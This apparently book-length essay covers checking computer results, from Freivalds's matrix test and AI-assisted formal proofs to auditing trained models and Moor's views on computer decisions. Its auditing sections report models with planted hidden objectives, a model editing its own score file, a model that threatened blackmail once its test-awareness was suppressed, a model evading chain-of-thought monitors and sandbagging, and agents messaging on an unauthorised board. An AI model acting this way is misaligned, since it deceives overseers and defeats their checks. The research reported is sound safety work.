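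Some checks use a few coin tosses instead of a certificate. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described one for checking the product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To get one entry in the product, a computer takes a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. If both matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, the product has a million entries and each takes 1,000 multiplications, so the ordinary method needs a billion multiplications.

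Suppose a computer multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, *A* and *B*, and outputs *C*. In Freivalds's test, the checker tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a column of 0s and 1s, *r*. The checker multiplies *B* by *r*, then *A* by the result, and separately multiplies *C* by *r*. If *C* is correct, the two answers must agree. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications of single numbers, so the test takes three million.

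A small example shows how a wrong answer can pass the check. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the computer gives 51 instead of 50. Two coin tosses give four possible columns.

| Column *r* | *A* × (*B* × *r*) | *C* × *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error passes |
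| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

The error passes half the time, and no wrong answer of any size passes more often. If *C* is wrong, subtracting it from the true product leaves a difference with at least one nonzero entry *d*. Once all the coins have landed except the one for that entry's column, the entry's row multiplied by *r* equals some number *s* if the last coin gives 0, and *s* + *d* if it gives 1. These cannot both be zero, so at least one of the two outcomes exposes the mistake.

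A wrong answer has a chance of at most one in 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, of passing twenty tests that each use fresh coin tosses. The twenty tests take 60 million multiplications, about 6 per cent of the work of redoing the calculation. The real saving is larger, since multiplying by 0 or 1 takes no work.

Freivalds's test is much better than sampling. If one entry in a million is wrong, recalculating 20 entries at random gives a one in 50,000 chance of finding it. Freivalds's test will almost certainly find it, because every entry of *C* can affect the comparison. The test works equally well whether the error came from a bug, a faulty chip or a dishonest programmer, provided that whoever produced *C* did not know the coin tosses in advance. Someone who knew them could build a wrong answer that passes, much as Volkswagen built cars that passed a test whose pattern it knew.

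The test establishes that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, but not that they were the right matrices to multiply. It also needs exact arithmetic, because with ordinary rounding even a correct answer would show a slight mismatch. The test works because whether the answer is right depends only on the numbers. A computer's warning of a missile attack cannot be checked this way, because whether it is right depends on what is happening outside the machine.

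### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. If true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

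Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. He published the proof itself only as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, another proof assistant. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. He thought a printed version would be far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

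The check took a day. On 21 November the organisation that develops Lean and the one that maintains Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, jointly certified the proof. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the checkers confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used no additional unproved assumptions. Several independent programs, written in different ways, then checked the reasoning, and Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two further tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the same as Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

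Alpöge said he had worked with Claude for about six weeks, so checking the proof took a small fraction of the time that finding it had taken. Tymoczko's story of Simon doesn't fit this case well, because nobody had to take Claude's word for anything, and the check would have been just as good if the proof had come from a lucky guess.

But a certificate is little help to people who want to know why the result is true. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited that somebody had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from an AI. Crooked Timber quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who earlier in the year had compared AI tools to a helicopter that drops people at their destination, so they miss what they would have learned on the way. Some of the discomfort with Appel and Haken's proof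 was probably of this kind, and more checking would not have removed it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not decided by early December whether to pay. Its rules call for publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president said the rules predated AI.

### The 722 manuscripts

Most of the mathematics that AI models produced in 2026 came with weaker guarantees. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model it had not made public. They fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result used as much computing as three hours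 of ChatGPT Pro, its more powerful paid service, and that it was also releasing Lean versions of "many of the proofs".

"Many" turned out to be about 42 per cent of the main results. OpenAI acknowledged that results without a Lean version might contain errors, and some of the manuscripts did. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a mistaken sign, which broke a central argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had taken from it. It also revised 14 more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported. Errors and repairs are normal in research mathematics, but these manuscripts also depend on one another. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions that relies on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release.

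Human readers could not check much of this work quickly. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that he worried about the half or more without a Lean version.

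Many of the papers are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. When the same mathematician asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, it called the result a serious hallucination (something an AI model makes up and states confidently). That answer is about as useful as Gemini's praise for the new four colour proof, since neither came with anything a reader could check.

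Someone still has to take responsibility for the results. When OpenAI released an earlier set of ten in August, it wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model had generated the arguments, that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions, and that the company took responsibility for their correctness. This partly answers Weizenbaum's complaint about systems with no author, but a reader who disagrees with a step still can't ask the author what it meant.

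### What people still have to trust

A person who accepts a formal proof trusts that the checker and the computer it runs on work correctly, and that the formal statement means what people think it means.

The checker can be wrong. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, published a Lean proof, made with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture was false. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's proof did not identify a number that never reaches 1. Its conclusion was only that such a number existed.

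When he looked into objections, he found that the same method could make Lean accept a plainly false statement, from which anything can be proved. Kiran Gopinathan, another researcher, reduced the problem to a few lines of code and reported it on 28 July. The fault was in Lean's kernel, which failed to check some parts of certain complicated definitions. Lean's developers proposed a fix about an hour after the report and released it the same day, according to *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

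This episode is a good reason to check important proofs with several kernels. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Wheeler's test for a corrupted compiler relies on the same reasoning. The argument is weaker if the programmers worked from the same mistaken description of the rules.

The hardware is less of a worry. A stray electrical fault is unlikely to happen twice in the same place, so running the check again on another machine deals with it. Such a fault is also far more likely to make the check reject a correct proof than accept a faulty one. Design faults are more serious because every chip of that design has them. In 1994 the American mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong, after his long calculations about prime numbers gave a different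 result on another computer.

The formal statement still has to be checked, and a second kernel can't help with that, because every kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The problem is manageable because the statement is usually short enough for a person to read. One of the October manuscripts takes 199 pages to prove a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's standard definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for trickery in it. But four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

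In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the paper with the Lean code. They reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the two did not match, and that the code often had stronger conditions on certain quantities than the corresponding results in the paper.

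The mismatch between the paper and the Lean code probably doesn't invalidate the solution. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If so, the Lean certificate would verify the theorem but not the paper's proof, and anyone reusing a step from the paper would have no guarantee that it is right.

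In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, "exists" in the mathematical sense, which is part of a million-dollar problem. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the proof, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, but said of the accompanying 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

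Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that this was the wrong kind of existence. The official problem description excludes a weak form of existence unless the solver also proves further properties, and Woit argued that OpenAI had proved only the weak form. The disagreement is about whether the certified statement is the one people wanted, and only people who know the subject can settle it. Woit did not claim that Lean had made a mistake.

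The health-risk score had the same problem, since it was a good answer to the wrong question. A formal proof makes the answer more certain, but someone still has to choose the question, and readers may be less likely to ask who chose the question once a computer has verified the result.

The same applies to ordinary software. Several companies now want to use Lean to prove that programs are free of bugs. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first write a formal specification of how the program should behave, and that even a verified program may behave in unexpected ways, since designers can't foresee everything that people will do with it. Attempting such a proof might well have exposed the fault in AT&T's switches. It would have found nothing wrong with SABRE if the specification had required the program to put American Airlines' flights first.

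## Inspecting a trained model whose rules nobody wrote

The people who certified Alpöge's proof did not need to know how Claude had found it. Few answers from AI models come with such a certificate. Someone who asks a model to summarise a contract has to judge the summary some other way, and one option is to inspect the model itself. Moor's three kinds of invisibility are a reasonable list of what to look for, but two of his assumptions from 1985 no longer hold. He assumed that anyone with access could read the program, and that a programmer had made every choice in it, if only by oversight.

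### How training sets the numbers

Suppose a program predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance by a number its developers do not know. They start the number at 1 and supply one example, a two-mile trip that cost $6. The program predicts $2, which is $4 too low. A training rule then raises the number by a tenth of the error times the distance, or 0.8. At 1.8 the program predicts $3.60, still $2.40 too low, so the rule adds another 0.48. After 12 adjustments the prediction is within a cent of $6 and the number is almost exactly 3. The developers never entered the 3 themselves, but it followed from the form of the calculation, the example and the training rule they chose.

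Developers train large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, on the same principle. The model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text, and the training rule shifts the model's numbers slightly to make the actual next word more likely. Further training then teaches the model to act as an assistant. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that researchers use in experiments, has about 70 billion numbers. Reading them at one a second would take about 2,200 years, seven times as long as checking the decisions in the four colour calculation.

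The main obstacle, more than length, is that a single number in a large model rarely means anything by itself. In the taxi program, a reader can see that 3 is the price per mile. The code that runs the model is readable, but it mostly multiplies and adds the numbers. Reading it teaches someone how models of this type work in general and almost nothing about what this one will do, whereas reading the four colour program teaches them the method of the proof. People can record every step of a trained model's calculation and still not understand the program, which differs from the problem Moor warned about, where they understand a program but not its calculations.

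Moor's other assumption also fails. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that a trained system sets part of its own program, not necessarily under human oversight. People may not know which parts come from their own instructions, which follow logically from those instructions, and which the system picked up from the data. Wood and Rebera therefore consider nearly all systems trained on large datasets opaque in principle as well as in practice. They count a system as opaque in principle even if people just don't yet know the relevant mathematics, so this kind of opacity may not be permanent. In practice, a company may replace a model within weeks, before anyone could finish reviewing it.

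People still decide what data to use and what to reward, and the health-risk score went wrong because somebody chose to predict cost. An auditor can examine those decisions much as Moor would have wanted, but the decisions don't determine how the model will reach its target or what else it will learn.

### Looking for planted behaviour

Ordinary testing can miss unwanted behaviour in a trained model, just as it missed the cheating in Volkswagen's software. An auditor who suspects such behaviour cannot find it by reading source code, so researchers have tested how well other methods work.

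*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025. Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in the way its answers earned rewards, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams of people then investigated the model with auditing tools, without being told the objective, and three of them found it.

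The design has a great advantage over ordinary auditing because the experimenters know the right answer and can grade the auditors. A bank never learns how many thefts its auditors missed. But four teams is a very small sample, and a team cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Participants also have good reason to think there is something to find.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search as often as they liked. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56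 models in all. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if another AI model judged at least one of the guesses to be right.

| What the agent could use | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus having the model continue raw text from many varied prompts | 58.0% |
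| Conversation, plus having the model write the user's messages, from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from an automatic tester called Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus shifting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The techniques did better than conversation alone only when a second AI model supplied the varied prompts. The gains also came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. For models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confession, no tool beat conversation by more than about two percentage points.

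The tools sometimes helped in ways a human investigator would recognise. The agent had the model that praised Anthropic's researchers write messages as if it were the user, and many of these imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

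In other cases the agent had the evidence but did not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool for reading the model's internal activity turned up the input and output formats of programming contests, which was close to the answer, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis, since checking one is easy. Moor had made much the same point about an accounting program that nobody knows where to point.

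It is unclear whether real audits would go better or worse. Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training of this kind leaves traces that researchers can read, and a tendency that developed gradually might not. But the agent ran on a fairly small model with a limited budget, and a stronger one might do better.

In all these experiments somebody planted the behaviour, just as Moor's invisible abuse always has an abuser. Hidden conduct can now occur without one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. No person intended this, so asking who stood to gain, as one would after a bank theft, would not have led an investigator to anyone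 who planned it.

### Specifications as house plans

Companies that train AI models now write down how they want the models to behave, as in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents are the house plans in Moor's comparison. Developers use them in training, for example by rewarding answers that follow the principles. No plan covers everything, and in the programs Moor described in 1985, programmers filled the gaps with their own judgment. In a trained model, whatever the data and rewards happened to favour fills the gaps, so there is no programmer who can explain those choices.

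Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps in model specs. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in conversations, then had AI models write requests where no reply could fully satisfy both values. In one request, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs.

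They put more than 300,000 of these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another AI model scored each reply from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores and set the threshold for significant disagreement at 1.5, the value when half the models score 6 and half score 3. More than 220,000 requests produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 divided most of them.

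This is a large-scale version of comparing two programs written for the same job. But the twelve models were not built to the same plans, so some of the disagreement may only show that the four companies wanted different things. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini models emotional depth, and the OpenAI and xAI models efficiency, and any of these priorities might have been deliberate.

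Five of the models are better evidence because they all came from OpenAI and were supposed to follow the same Model Spec, which Zhang and colleagues called the only detailed specification then public. Three AI judges compared the models' replies with the document and voted. The judges found fault with all five replies to 1.1 per cent of requests in a random sample, but to 5.1 per cent of requests where the five models disagreed strongly. When five very different replies all fail, the rules themselves probably conflict, because otherwise at least one reply would likely have been permitted. Under the Model Spec, models were supposed to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid providing dangerous information, and these instructions can conflict when a request has both a legitimate use and a harmful one.

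Elsewhere the document was too vague to show which reply was better. One user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer forms of protection. The judges passed every reply. The replies are like Moor's different houses built from one set of plans, and the difference between them would matter to a frightened user.

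The judges also had trouble interpreting the specification. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of replies. They disagreed, for instance, about a reply that helped a parent design a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge found no false statements in it, while another thought that leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate. A company that uses AI judges to enforce its specification therefore has to check how the judges interpret it.

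All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec required them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Because the models agreed with one another, only comparing their responses with the Model Spec revealed the discrepancy. The refusal may be right and the rule wrong, but OpenAI at least has a written rule that it can defend or change.

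The researchers designed the requests to cause conflict, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary users run into a gap. AI models also wrote the requests, scored the replies and judged them, so a blind spot common to all the models could have affected every stage.

### Reading the reasoning a model writes down

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The written steps become part of the model's input as it continues, so they can affect the answer, much as notes on paper help a person with long division. If the chain of thought were complete, it would remove much of Moor's worry about invisible calculation, because people could read the reasoning in English instead of having to follow billions of multiplications.

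Researchers test how complete a model's written reasoning is by influencing the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions the influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a typical version of this test. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question, note the model's answer, and then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option, chosen at random. If the model switches to that option, the hint very likely caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

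How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time.

Suppose these rates held elsewhere, and an auditor has 200 answers, half of which came with a helpful hint. At 2 per cent, the hint appears in the reasoning in two cases. That leaves 198 answers with no mention of a hint, and 98 of these had one anyway. If no hint appears in the reasoning, the chance that there was one falls only from 50 per cent to about 49.5 per cent. With harmful hints it would fall to about 5 per cent. An auditor may not know which kind of hint she is dealing with, and so may not know how much she can infer when none is mentioned.

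*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues against this test because reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A student who hears her professor's opinion may reconsider the question, find a good argument for that answer and write down only the argument, which is part of why she gave the answer. This is a fair defence of the reasoning, but it is less reassuring to an auditor looking for influence. A travel agent in 1983 could also have given sound reasons for choosing an American Airlines flight without mentioning that it was on the top line of the screen.

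Another way to test the reasoning is to tamper with it. *Lie to Me* describes how Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after someone damages the reasoning, the model was probably not relying on it.

How much the reasoning reveals can also vary between models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared there and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Gizmodo quoted stronger wording from OpenAI's safety documentation,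 "a substantial decrease", and noted that OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper calling chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

OpenAI stressed that most of this evidence came from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, and it said the model was better behaved overall. On more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But this count is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it, so some of the improvement might be due to Astra revealing less. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

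The models' design may make this more urgent. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a "looped" architecture, in which a model passes its internal activity through the same stages repeatedly and can do more work before it writes anything. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not follow the models' reasoning at all.

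### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. For each word, it keeps a long list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. By the last layer, this list determines which word the model will produce next. Researchers have been trying for years to work out what the numbers represent in the middle layers.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that translates part of this activity into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is a short account, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the mathematics. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the list at a middle layer would alter the list at the final layer, for the current word and for every later one. They average these effects over a thousand varied texts, because they want to know what a pattern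 generally makes the model likely to say, and any single text would also reflect its own peculiarities. The averages form a table, *J*, for each layer. To read a list *h*, they multiply it by *J* and then by *W*, the model's own table for turning a final list into word scores:

scores = *W* × *J* × *h* (after a routine rescaling of *J* × *h*)

The method outputs the words with the highest scores. The researchers named it the Jacobian lens because mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian.

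A reading of the model's internals might be a coincidence, so the researchers also edited what they found. They gave Claude a sentence to finish about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude answered 8, and the word "spider" appeared in its middle layers, though not in the question or the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. This is much better evidence of how Claude reached its answer than a chain of thought, because it shows that the pattern affects the answer.

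The researchers then used the lens to look for misbehaviour. In one staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and found material it could use to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but it never did so. While it was still reading the emails, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off the patterns connected with being in a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

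The model had apparently behaved better partly because it recognised a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, though nobody at Anthropic seems to have intended this. Switching off the patterns served roughly the same purpose as the road tests, but it may also disturb the model in other ways, whereas driving a car on a road does not alter the car.

The method can also reveal misconduct in progress. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation". In a model that other researchers had trained to write sabotaged code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary programming requests.

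Single words leave a lot to interpretation, however. "Manipulation" could reflect a plan or just label what was happening in the file, and the lens doesn't produce sentences that would show which. The researchers call it an imperfect tool that captures only part of the structure that interests them. In its basic form it finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. In roughly the first third of the layers its readings are mostly noise.

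The patterns the lens finds also make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. So the lens covers the activity that matters most for a deliberate plan. It might miss a bias that works automatically, the way the model produces grammatical Spanish, so an auditor who found nothing suspicious could rule out only some problems.

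It is not yet clear how useful the method is to someone who does not already know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, a simpler predecessor of the Jacobian lens gave the agent little benefit, though the newer version might do better. Training can also change what the lens shows. The Anthropic researchers trained a model to write reflections based on the company's constitution when it was interrupted and asked to. Afterwards, words like "honest" and "ethical" appeared in its internal activity even when nobody asked, and its dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing those patterns raised the score to 0.22. This result is encouraging for improving models, but it also means that developers who train heavily on what an instrument shows could improve the readings more than the behaviour.

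Some researchers now combine the two kinds of evidence. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use a similar method to track which concepts appear in each layer of a model as it writes each word of its reasoning. They train a second program to recognise the patterns that accompany unfaithful reasoning, and report that the approach also works on other datasets and types of model. But someone first has to decide which examples count as unfaithful, which raises the disagreement about hints again.

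### What Moor foresaw and what he missed

Moor expected computers to help make the invisible visible, and most of the methods in this section depend on them. AI models now write the test questions, judge the answers and investigate other models, so an auditor's tools are sometimes as opaque as the models being audited. After the July incident, METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, and its investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

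Moor saw that a program could contain values its programmers did not know about, but he still traced those values to a programmer's decision. Much of a trained model's behavior doesn't come from any such decision.

Moor did not consider machines that learn, although Wiener had written about the self-adjusting draughts program 25 years earlier. This may be because Moor's account of logical malleability assumed that people could describe the operations that lead from inputs to outputs. Developers can now supply examples of inputs and outputs and leave the operations to the training rule, so computers can do things that nobody knows how to describe. When one of these computers goes wrong, an auditor has no written description to compare it with.

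## Judging whether a machine is competent to decide

If nobody can read a machine's rules, people can still look at how its decisions turn out. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), six years before his essay on invisibility, Moor proposed judging computers mainly this way. He hoped to avoid both "computerphilia and computerphobia" by treating most of the question as a matter of evidence.

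### Can a computer decide anything?

Moor answered the objection that computers do not make decisions at all by distinguishing two senses of "decide". In the narrow sense, deciding is just settling on something, as when someone picks a card in a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes first working out the possible courses of action and weighing them. His example of a computer deciding in the broad sense was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, apparently the one that Wiener had cited. It looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position by a weighted sum of features of the board, and adjusted the weights as it played. It could not have worked through the whole game, which would have involved about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of moves.

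Moor thought that decisions need not be conscious, because people choose their clothes or drive through heavy traffic without noticing that they are making decisions. He also considered the objection that people merely use computers to make decisions. He answered that a country also uses its president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. He thought this mattered because people who deny that computers make decisions are likely to underestimate how much control they are handing over.

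### Records and justifications

Moor's central claim was that a computer's ability at any intellectual task is a matter of fact, and that people can gather evidence about it. For most kinds of decision, he thought, nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match people. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in the visible future". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had concluded in 1972 that further significant progress was extremely unlikely, a forecast that has since failed. Moor thought the evidence supported neither prediction. A program called DENDRAL could already compete with the best human experts at identifying the structure of certain families of molecules, but in most of chemistry computers did no better than a novice.

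People can judge a decision-maker's performance by its record of past decisions and by the justifications offered for them. How much each counts depends on the standards for that sort of decision. When the standards are clear, people can score each decision, or each series of decisions, as right or wrong. In Moor's example of betting on horses, a bettor's record of wins and losses matters far more than how well he can explain his picks.

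The word "routinely" matters because a few successes can be luck. If 1,000 people guess the results of ten races, each between two evenly matched horses, about one of them will get all ten right by chance. Someone who hears only about that person's record may think he is good at picking winners. Moor similarly argued that the draughts program, although it had beaten a champion, would need a substantial record against a variety of opponents to establish its competence.

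When standards are fuzzy, at least some decisions are hard to classify as right or wrong. Moor's examples are choosing a career and grading students' work. The justifications for decisions matter more as the standards get fuzzier. For example, nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but a colleague can read the reasons he gives for them.

Moor's example of a computer working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for hospital patients with bacterial infections. The doctor entered laboratory results and other information, and the program identified the likely organisms, prompted the doctor for details such as allergies and kidney function, and recommended a treatment. It had more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion, and it could show the doctor how it had reached its conclusions. A doctor could therefore check its advice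 without knowing its overall record. That record could never be fully clear, because experts sometimes disagreed about the right treatment. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable.

That figure should be compared with how often the experts would have accepted one another's recommendations. If they would have accepted only 75 per cent, MYCIN was about as good as an expert, but if they would have accepted 95 per cent, it was worse.

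People can also examine a computer's internal workings. Moor thought this useful but not essential, since we judge other people competent without looking inside them. It is most useful when a decision calls for a justification that the computer cannot give, and while programmers are still developing the program. He saw little point in asking whether a computer decides in the same way as a person, because the answer depends on how one describes the process. Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead, as a person does, but unlike a person it evaluated the board with a polynomial.

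Moor wanted people to ask, whenever a computer makes decisions, what the nature of its supposed competence is and how anyone has demonstrated it. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when the computer had only worked out which fifth of the staff had the least seniority. It may have been competent at sorting employees by length of service, but the managers had decided on the layoff.

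### Three maxims and one prohibition

Even a competent computer might be the wrong one to decide. Moor considered three general rules about this and rejected all of them.

1. *Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.* Moor agreed that a computer that chose which shoe a person put on first would make life worse. But if a computer could diagnose illness and recommend treatment far better than people could, he thought that the lives saved would be a powerful moral argument for letting it.
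2. *Computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently.* Some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space journeys, is so boring or dangerous that it may be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from a computer than to make people do it.
3. *Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.* Suppose that computers drove cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers, and that accidents soared whenever people took over. Moor thought there would then be a persuasive case for not letting people take over.

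All three counterexamples depend on consequences, because Moor wanted people to treat computer decisions as a means to their ends. Someone who thinks patients have a right to make certain choices, even badly, will not find the first convincing. The third is stronger, but it does not distinguish overriding a single decision from withdrawing the whole system. A passenger who cannot grab the wheel loses little if the public can still take the cars off the road after a bad year. A system that nobody could withdraw would be much harder to defend.

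Moor then proposed one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or the priorities among them. People judge decisions by goals such as human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth, and there are no further goals by which to judge a change in these. He wanted to rule out, for example, a computer that promoted the welfare of computers at the expense of people. He did not think the prohibition would restrict computers very much, since people rarely change their basic goals.

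Moor also wrote that computers of the kind he was discussing are not persons and so are not morally or legally responsible for what they decide. People therefore have a continuing responsibility to ask whether a computer is competent, and why using it is better than using a person in a particular case. His main fear was that strong pressures, such as economic incentives, would stop them from asking.

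### If a good record is enough, why does invisibility matter?

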